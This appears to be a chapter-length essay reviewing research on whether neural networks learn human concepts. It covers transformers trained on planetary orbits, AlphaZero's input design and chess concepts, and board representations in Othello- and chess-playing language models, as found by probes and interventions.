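To find out what the predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network extrapolates from a few examples. The experimenter first specifies the state of the system according to a theory, which for Newton's theory means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The experimenter then invents many small tasks whose correct answer is a simple function of the state, such as twice the distance minus the speed. Vafa and colleagues used 100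 tasks with 100 examples each and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each task.

The last step is to compare the copies' answers for new orbits. If two planets in different solar systems have almost the same state, any simple function of the state gives almost the same answer for both. Each copy should do the same if it extrapolates from the state. Vafa and colleagues compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly.

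The transformer did badly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. (The same probe gave poor results for networks trained on the board game Othello.)

Vafa and colleagues also tested the concept of force itself. They trained the transformer further on 1 percent of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a formula search on its predictions. They did this for five samples of test points, which they call galaxies:

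| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | Includes distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples are predictions by the same network on the same test set, and the different laws may simply come from the search for formulas. If no short formula fits the predictions well, the search will return whichever odd formula happens to fit each sample best.

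The search method can find Newton's law, since it did so in all five samples when the researchers applied it to an oracle's predictions. The oracle estimated each force from the two most similar known cases, judging similarity by the true masses, positions and velocities. This gave it a large advantage, because it started with the variables physicists use, which the transformer would have had to discover.

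Mass is especially hard to infer because a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration and so has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Lemos and colleagues estimated Venus's mass poorly for much the same reason. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two known forces from each test system, after which only the distance varied within a system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The search then returned a force proportional to m₁/e^r, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

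### Failing a test of a concept without lacking it

Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the force test to three 2025 language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, but was not told that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models were trained on a great deal of physics text, so they almost certainly had the concept of gravity, but they failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers. A network can therefore fail this kind of test even if it has the concept.

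In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a clear example in a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues had reconstructed a street map from the routes it produced. The map was full of impossible streets, and they concluded that the transformer was far from having learned the real one.

Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the network. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from its internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. When they changed the activity to that of an intersection next to the destination, the network next made the move that would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one case for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test. The impossible streets arose mainly because the network stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns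 of activity, which it sometimes confused on long, unusual routes.

The planet transformer might likewise contain concepts that its behaviour doesn't reveal. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined its internal representation of position and found a more basic problem. Which points in space are close together is obvious to a person and available to a graph network, but this transformer had to learn it from the data. At first, its position bins 3,500 and 3,501 were as unrelated as two arbitrary words.

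It learned this only roughly. A linear probe for recovering the coordinate from the network's representation of each bin reached an R² of about 0.86 (the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect). A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that can't accurately represent the distance between two bodies will have trouble learning how force depends on it. The network might store position in a form that a linear probe misses, but Liu and colleagues showed in small experiments that a good linear map can emerge with fewer bins or more data.

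### Smooth coordinates, noisy training and a short memory

Liu and colleagues restored three general assumptions, one after another. They used a simpler task than Vafa and colleagues did, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun whose mass was always the same.

The first assumption was that space is smooth. The transformer received the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, so nearby points were similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the weaker results with ordinary numbers to errors that build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions. A slightly wrong position leads to a worse one, and after a few dozen steps the planet may crash into the sun or fly away.

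The second assumption, that predictions should be stable, dealt with this. During training, the researchers added random noise to the earlier positions but still had the network predict the correct next position, which taught it to recover from small errors. With a moderate amount of noise, the network with ordinary coordinates predicted better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

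The third assumption was that only the recent past matters. Liu and colleagues varied how many earlier positions the transformer could use, from 100 down to 2, and applied linear probes to its internal activity. Some probes looked for the force on the planet. Others looked for the properties of the ellipse, namely the lengths of its long and short axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation. These are the approximate R² values:

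| What the probes looked for | Memory of 2 positions | Memory of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Properties of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The force probes left about a hundredth as much variation unexplained in the short-memory network as in the long-memory one. The long-memory network had a similar advantage when the probes looked for the ellipse, and networks with intermediate memory lengths fell in between. Liu and colleagues call the short-memory network Newtonian because it computes forces from the current situation, and the long-memory network Keplerian because it fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues the curve.

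The Keplerian network predicted distant positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater resistance to noise, which makes sense because the network can average over many positions. In their units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1. The best noise level was 0.1 per coordinate, and the positions were 0.2 time units apart. Estimating the speed from just two such positions would give a typical error of 0.1 × √2 / 0.2, or about 0.7. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours Kepler's theory on this task. The network came to use forces only when the designers limited its memory.

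### Whether two positions amount to Newton's theory

Liu and colleagues say that such assumptions need not "know that much about the underlying law". Smoothness and stability fit this description because they would apply equally well to the path of a ball or a bird, but a memory of exactly two positions is much more specific.

A planet with no force on it would continue in a straight line, covering the same distance in each step. Newton's theory adds a correction for acceleration. For small time steps Δt,

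next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

On the circular orbit of radius 1, with time steps of 0.2, the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199), but it arrives at (0.980, 0.199). The difference is −0.040 in the first coordinate. Dividing by 0.2² gives an acceleration of about −1, which is what Newton's law predicts at this distance.

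A network given only these two positions can easily learn the straight-line part, but to predict accurately it must add a correction very close to the acceleration. Since the planet's mass is constant, force is proportional to acceleration, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions almost certainly computes something like a force. A network given 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse.

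Liu and colleagues also based the number two on Newton's equation, which is second-order, meaning that it determines acceleration. Position and velocity together therefore fix what happens next, and two positions are enough to estimate both. If forces determined velocity instead of acceleration, one position would be enough.

The assumption doesn't include the law of gravity, however. A two-step network could also learn a force that falls as 1/r, or one that grows with distance like the pull of a spring. Liu and colleagues in effect supplied the form of the second law and left the transformer to learn how force depends on position. They supplied less than Lemos and colleagues did, but the transformer also had less to learn. Because the sun's mass never changed, it didn't have to learn a concept of mass.

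Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, made a weaker assumption. They trained a network to reproduce the changing distance between a light body and a heavy one, and required only that its hidden variables follow some differential equation. Each variable's rate of change then depends only on the variables' present values and the starting distance. They tried networks with one to four hidden variables and kept two, the smallest number that reproduced the data well.

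The network can therefore discover from data that two quantities are needed. But these weren't distance and velocity themselves. Each was a mixture of the two, of the form

h = a × distance + b × velocity + c

with its own constants a, b and c. Like the mixtures of colour and position in the section on objects, these fit the data as well as the separate quantities would. When Li and colleagues added the assumption that the equation was second-order, by requiring one variable to be the rate of change of the other, the network separated distance from velocity.

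They found the same pattern in a problem inspired by Copernicus. The network received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. It learned two hidden variables that changed at constant speed, each a combination of the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun. It had switched from an Earth-centred description to a Sun-centred one without being programmed to. But the Sun-centred description was especially simple here because the simulated planets moved in perfect circles.

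These results suggest that assuming a short memory is fairly general, while assuming "exactly two positions" builds in part of Newton's theory. A network with the general assumption can learn how many quantities matter, but it needed the more specific assumption to divide them up as physicists do.

### Adding physics through the training objective

Designers can also leave the transformer's bins and long memory in place and add physics elsewhere. Christou, Kar and colleagues (November 2026) did this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, with a transformer about the same size as Vafa and colleagues'. One version was trained to predict each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Angular momentum depends on a planet's mass, distance from its star and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. The extra task improved the transformer's forecasts, even though the angular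 momentum predictions weren't used to produce them.

Another version had an added rotation-equivariant component that uses the relative positions and motions of the other bodies to compute how each body should move. This version also forecast better than an otherwise matching transformer.

The improvement from angular momentum shows that a human concept can be useful to a network that wasn't built around it. It doesn't show that the network would arrive at the concept by itself, because people calculated the labels. Christou and colleagues also warn that a network can get better at reporting a physical quantity without making more reliable long-range forecasts.

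### Two human theories of the same orbits

In Liu and colleagues' work, one design choice, the length of the network's memory, determined whether the network resembled Kepler's theory of ellipses or Newton's theory of forces, although nothing about the planets changed. Both theories are human concepts, so a supporter of the natural abstraction hypothesis could count either result as agreement with people, but the hypothesis would then predict less than it seems to.

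Linear probes also find only what the experimenter looks for. Liu and colleagues looked for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had described them. If the network had used a third description that no physicist has thought of, these probes would have missed it, and might still have given high scores if that description was closely related to a familiar one. The two known theories are themselves closely related. In units where the sun's pull has strength 1, the long half-axis a of the ellipse follows from the planet's distance r and speed s:

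1/a = 2/r − s²

Any network that represents distance and speed therefore has enough information to calculate the size of the ellipse. This may partly explain why even the mismatched probes reached about 0.9. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that it can only test a theory specified beforehand.

Interventions like those of Beckmann and colleagues would be stronger evidence. If changing the force represented inside the short-memory network made the planet's predicted path curve accordingly, the network would be using the force and not merely containing information about it.

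Liu argues in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that more than one model of the world can be accurate. People can predict where a ball will land without Newton's equations, probably by extending its curved path. Liu adds that people in a parallel universe with the same physical laws might have developed a fundamentally different theory.

Liu also suggests in the post that more varied tasks could lead networks to learn Newton's laws without a restricted memory. Fitting ellipses works for a single planet but fails for chaotic motion, such as that of three bodies of similar mass, while Newton's laws cover both. This would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns learners in a rich world, whereas a simulation with one planet and one sun puts little pressure on a network to learn forces rather than ellipses.

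There is some evidence that variety has this effect. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on problems in mechanics, starting each from different random weights. Physicists have two standard ways to derive motion from energy, named after Hamilton and Lagrange. On textbook problems, the networks settled on one or the other. As the researchers added physical systems, the networks tended to converge, though they sometimes formed separate groups with different theories. On less standard problems, only Lagrange's description continued to work. But the researchers had designed the networks around these two descriptions, so the variety of tasks was selecting between theories that people had supplied.

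## Board games: models given the board and models given only the moves

A designer can put concepts into a network through its input as well as its layers. Board games show this clearly, because the rules define every position exactly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), receives input already divided by square and kind of piece. Other networks receive only a list of moves and must learn from it that there is a board.

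### AlphaZero's input

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the chess input as a stack of 8 by 8 grids, or planes. One plane has a 1 on every square where the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Another does the same for that player's knights, and so on.

| What the planes show | Planes |
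|---|---|
| Pieces of the player to move, by type | 6 for each of 8 positions |
| Pieces of the opponent, by type | 6 for each of 8 positions |
| Whether the position has occurred before | 2 for each of 8 positions |
| Colour of the player to move | 1 |
| Number of moves played | 1 |
| Which castling moves each player may still make | 4 |
| Number of moves without progress, for the 50-move draw rule | 1 |

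The input has 14 planes for each of eight positions, the current one and the seven before it, plus 7 more planes, for a total of 14 × 8 + 7 = 119. The program also orients the board to the point of view of the player to move. "Bishop" and "my piece" are therefore basic units before training begins, as "body" was in the graph network that Lemos and colleagues trained on the solar system.

The moves have a similar format. For each of the 64 squares, the network assigns a probability to each of 73 ways of moving a piece from there, such as three squares diagonally or a particular knight's jump. Using a plain list of moves instead made training slightly slower but gave almost the same final strength.

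The network has 20 blocks of convolutional layers between its input and output. These layers apply the same 3 by 3 filters at every square. Silver and colleagues point out that this design suits Go better than chess. Stones in Go follow the same rules almost everywhere on the board, and captures depend on neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can cross the board in one move. Each 3 by 3 layer carries information only one square further, so connecting opposite corners of a chessboard takes seven layers.

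### What the designers removed

AlphaZero has less built-in knowledge than the programs before it. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games. Its main network received 48 planes, many of which described Go concepts its designers had chosen. Some counted a group's liberties (the empty points next to it) or the stones a move would capture. Others marked moves that would win a ladder, a zigzag chase that beginners learn to recognise.

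In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games or these features. Its input was 17 planes showing the two players' stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it was. But its designers used the symmetry of the Go board, which looks the same after quarter turns and reflections. They trained the network on all eight versions of each position, and during play they rotated or reflected positions at random before the network evaluated them.

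AlphaZero dropped this too, because chess and shogi don't have these symmetries. It left them out even for Go, and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The programs differed in other ways, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetries, but AlphaZero could evidently play very well without them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero's design and training method are general, but each network's knowledge is specific to one game.

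The computer scientist Richard Sutton used chess and Go as leading examples in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on the history of AI. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In his view, general methods such as search and learning eventually do better because they keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. He concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than build in what people have already discovered.

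The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the system. One of his examples was convolution, a human design that builds in shift symmetry, which a network would otherwise need far more computation to learn from data.

AlphaZero beat programs full of expert chess knowledge, but Silver and colleagues report that it still received the complete rules, input planes that match the grid of the board, and special planes for castling and repetition. It also used the rules to simulate possible continuations before each move. Sutton's argument is about how to build strong programs. A program can be built that way and still share concepts with people partly because of its input.

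### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in a version of AlphaZero that had played only against itself. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten evaluation rules, and programmed another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every block of the network and at many points during training. A penalty forced each probe to use only a small share of the network's activity.

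They also trained probes on the raw input, to see what the network added to it, and on random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything. They used the earliest saved versions of the network as a nearly untrained comparison.

| Concept | Relation to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One player's piece count | Sum over that player's planes | Available in the input and in every layer throughout training |
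| Difference in material | Weighted sum over both players' planes | Probes found it only after training |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | Depends on how pieces move and what blocks them | Accuracy rose with training and through the layers |
| Stockfish's overall score | Combines many concepts | Very low R² for the first 16,000 steps, above 0.75 in later layers from 64,000 |
| Pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Depends on the positions of several pieces | Low accuracy even at its best |

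Material is nearly present in the input. In the simpler of two versions that McGrath and colleagues tested, a player's material is

pawns + 3 × knights + 3 × bishops + 5 × rooks + 9 × queens

A linear formula can calculate the difference between the players exactly from the raw planes, by giving each of the player's pawn squares a weight of 1, each of the opponent's a weight of −1, and so on. But the formula needs about 600 input values, and the penalty kept the probes from using that many. Training therefore put the difference into a more compact form.

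The relative values of the pieces are better evidence of agreement with people, since nothing in the input makes a queen worth more than a knight. McGrath and colleagues estimated these values by predicting AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the differences in piece counts. After about 128,000 of the million training steps, the values were close to the ones people use.

King safety is much further from the input. Stockfish calculates it from the number and kind of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the pawns sheltering it and several other factors. These depend on where pieces stand relative to each other, so no weighted sum over the planes can calculate king safety. McGrath and colleagues tested whether six Stockfish concepts together could predict AlphaZero's evaluations. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at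 about 32,000.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He found that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly through a better grasp of material, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

The planes guarantee agreement about what a bishop is, but they have little bearing on agreement about king safety. That agreement probably comes from the game itself, since a player who neglects the king loses. But this evidence is correlational. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and they didn't change the network's activity to see whether its play changed. Some of the probes' failures may also come from the method, since many of the concepts they missed involve pawns, and the penalty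 makes it hard to detect anything spread over many pieces.

AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down, whereas recorded human play began almost entirely with the king's pawn and gradually added alternatives. Chance had a large influence on which moves AlphaZero came to prefer. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four training runs strongly preferred a knight move as Black's reply, and the other two preferred a pawn move. In human opening theory, the two replies are about equally good, so either choice would have counted as agreement with people.

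A later paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts that people lack. It found features in AlphaZero's games that don't occur in human games, and four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the new concepts.

### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, which is simpler than chess, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a straight line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 "words", one for each square that is empty at the start.

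The input did not indicate which squares were neighbours. Training would have gone just as well if the squares had been given random names, much as shuffling the pixels made no difference to Neyshabur's fully connected networks. The network could therefore learn the layout only from the games. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, with no human strategy.

After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the retrained network still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time on games with that opening.

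They then trained probes to recover the content of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes did little better than on an untrained network, but slightly more complex ones succeeded. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also work if they look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". These are the best accuracies:

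| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Li and colleagues, non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 74.6% |
| Nanda and colleagues, linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% | 37% |

The 37 percent baseline is probably too low to be fair, because always answering "empty" would be right about 53 percent of the time. The figures from Li and colleagues are safer to use. They also show that an untrained network preserves a good deal of information about the moves.

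The choice of labels matters because a network can perfectly represent whether a disc belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is, yet still fail a linear test for black and white. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. Suppose a linear formula am + bt + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which together imply c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which together imply c < 0. No formula can satisfy both.

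AlphaZero's designers had chosen the same description, with separate planes for the current player's pieces and the opponent's, and Othello-GPT learned it without being given it. This agreement gives some support to the view that designers choose structure because it suits the problem. The Othello-GPT result also shows how an experimenter who probes for the wrong version of a human concept can mistakenly conclude that the network lacks it.

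Part of the board can be read almost directly from the input, as with material in chess. A square is occupied once its name appears in the list of moves, and it stays occupied. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy after the network's first attention step. The owner of a disc is harder to work out, because later moves may flip the disc several times.

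Both teams also changed the network's representation of the board. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity so that their probe detected a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that could never arise in a legal game. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction their linear probe had found to the network's activity. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves, which the probes alone couldn't show.

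In the second half of the game, however, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer of the model than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules that don't require the whole board may be enough at that stage, when most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves.

The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA and Qwen, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. But all seven are transformers, so their results are far from independent.

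### Chess from a string of characters

Karvonen (2024) repeated the experiment with chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. A transformer trained on 16 million games that people had played online, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It learned to predict the next character, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal.

Linear probes identified the content of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6 percent accuracy. They reached 74.7 percent even on an untrained network, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty and a probe can do fairly well by mostly predicting "blank".

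Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and removed it from the network's internal board, without changing the text of the game. Before the edit, 40.5 percent of the network's moves would have been legal with the piece missing, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move that piece. After the edit, 92 percent were legal. The edit sometimes blurred the positions of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

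The network also represented how strong the players were. A probe told weak players from strong ones with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network. When Karvonen started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7 percent of them against a weak setting of Stockfish. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activity raised the win rate to 43.2 percent. The network had apparently treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and so predicted more weak moves.

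### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues, whose planet transformer failed to extrapolate from Newton's laws, found a similar weakness in Othello networks. They trained five kinds of network on lists of moves, and at least 99 percent of each network's top predictions were legal. They then used their inductive bias probe, which retrains copies of a network on small invented tasks. In each task, every board had a random label of 0 or 1, and the copy learned from 100 examples.

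One score measures whether a copy gives the same answer when different sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the other whether it distinguishes between different boards. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The other four networks in the table process a sequence step by step and carry a running summary forward.

| Network | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained |
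|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello helped all the networks except the transformer treat the same board alike, but it made all five worse at distinguishing different boards.

The networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. For pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, the trained transformer scored 0.458, compared with 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The other networks showed the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues also retrained a network to reconstruct the whole board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

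This fits the training task, since a network trained only to predict the next legal move would gain little from emphasising differences that don't affect it. A transformer can also use the complete list of moves at every step, so it needn't carry the whole board forward. But boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, so some of the merging may reflect general similarity.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues got more favourable results when they retrained the networks to tell which colour had more discs. The transformer that had first learned Othello was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights. The set of legal moves doesn't determine which colour is ahead, so the trained network must have had usable information beyond it. This agrees with the probe and intervention results of Li and colleagues and of Nanda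 and colleagues. The network represents the board, but it doesn't reliably use that representation when retrained on a new task with few examples and random labels.

### What a list of moves still supplies

These transformers received much less than AlphaZero, but the notation still gave them some human structure. Every Othello move is written as one of the squares that people use, so the network had to learn how the squares fit together but didn't have to discover that the board consists of separate places.

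Chess notation supplies more information. In "Nf3", the N stands for a knight, the f for a column and the 3 for a row. Karvonen's network received these as separate characters, so squares in the same column shared a letter and squares in the same row shared a number. The notation also marks captures and checks. The network started without the rules of chess, but its input included a coordinate system and names for most of the pieces.

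*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) shows that a suitable notation lets researchers test a model's record of the board with simple prompts. If each move gives its starting and ending squares, for example, a researcher can enter a starting square and check whether the model continues with a square that the piece there can reach. The paper also shows that giving a model the board during training helps when there are few games to learn from.

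The evidence from models trained on move lists is strongest for the layout of the board and the positions of the pieces. Karvonen tested for pieces and players' strength, but not for strategic concepts such as king safety. Even if the network had such a concept, it could have learned it from the human games it was trained to predict. A transformer trained on the moves of AlphaZero's self-play games would avoid this problem, and it would have neither piece planes nor convolution.
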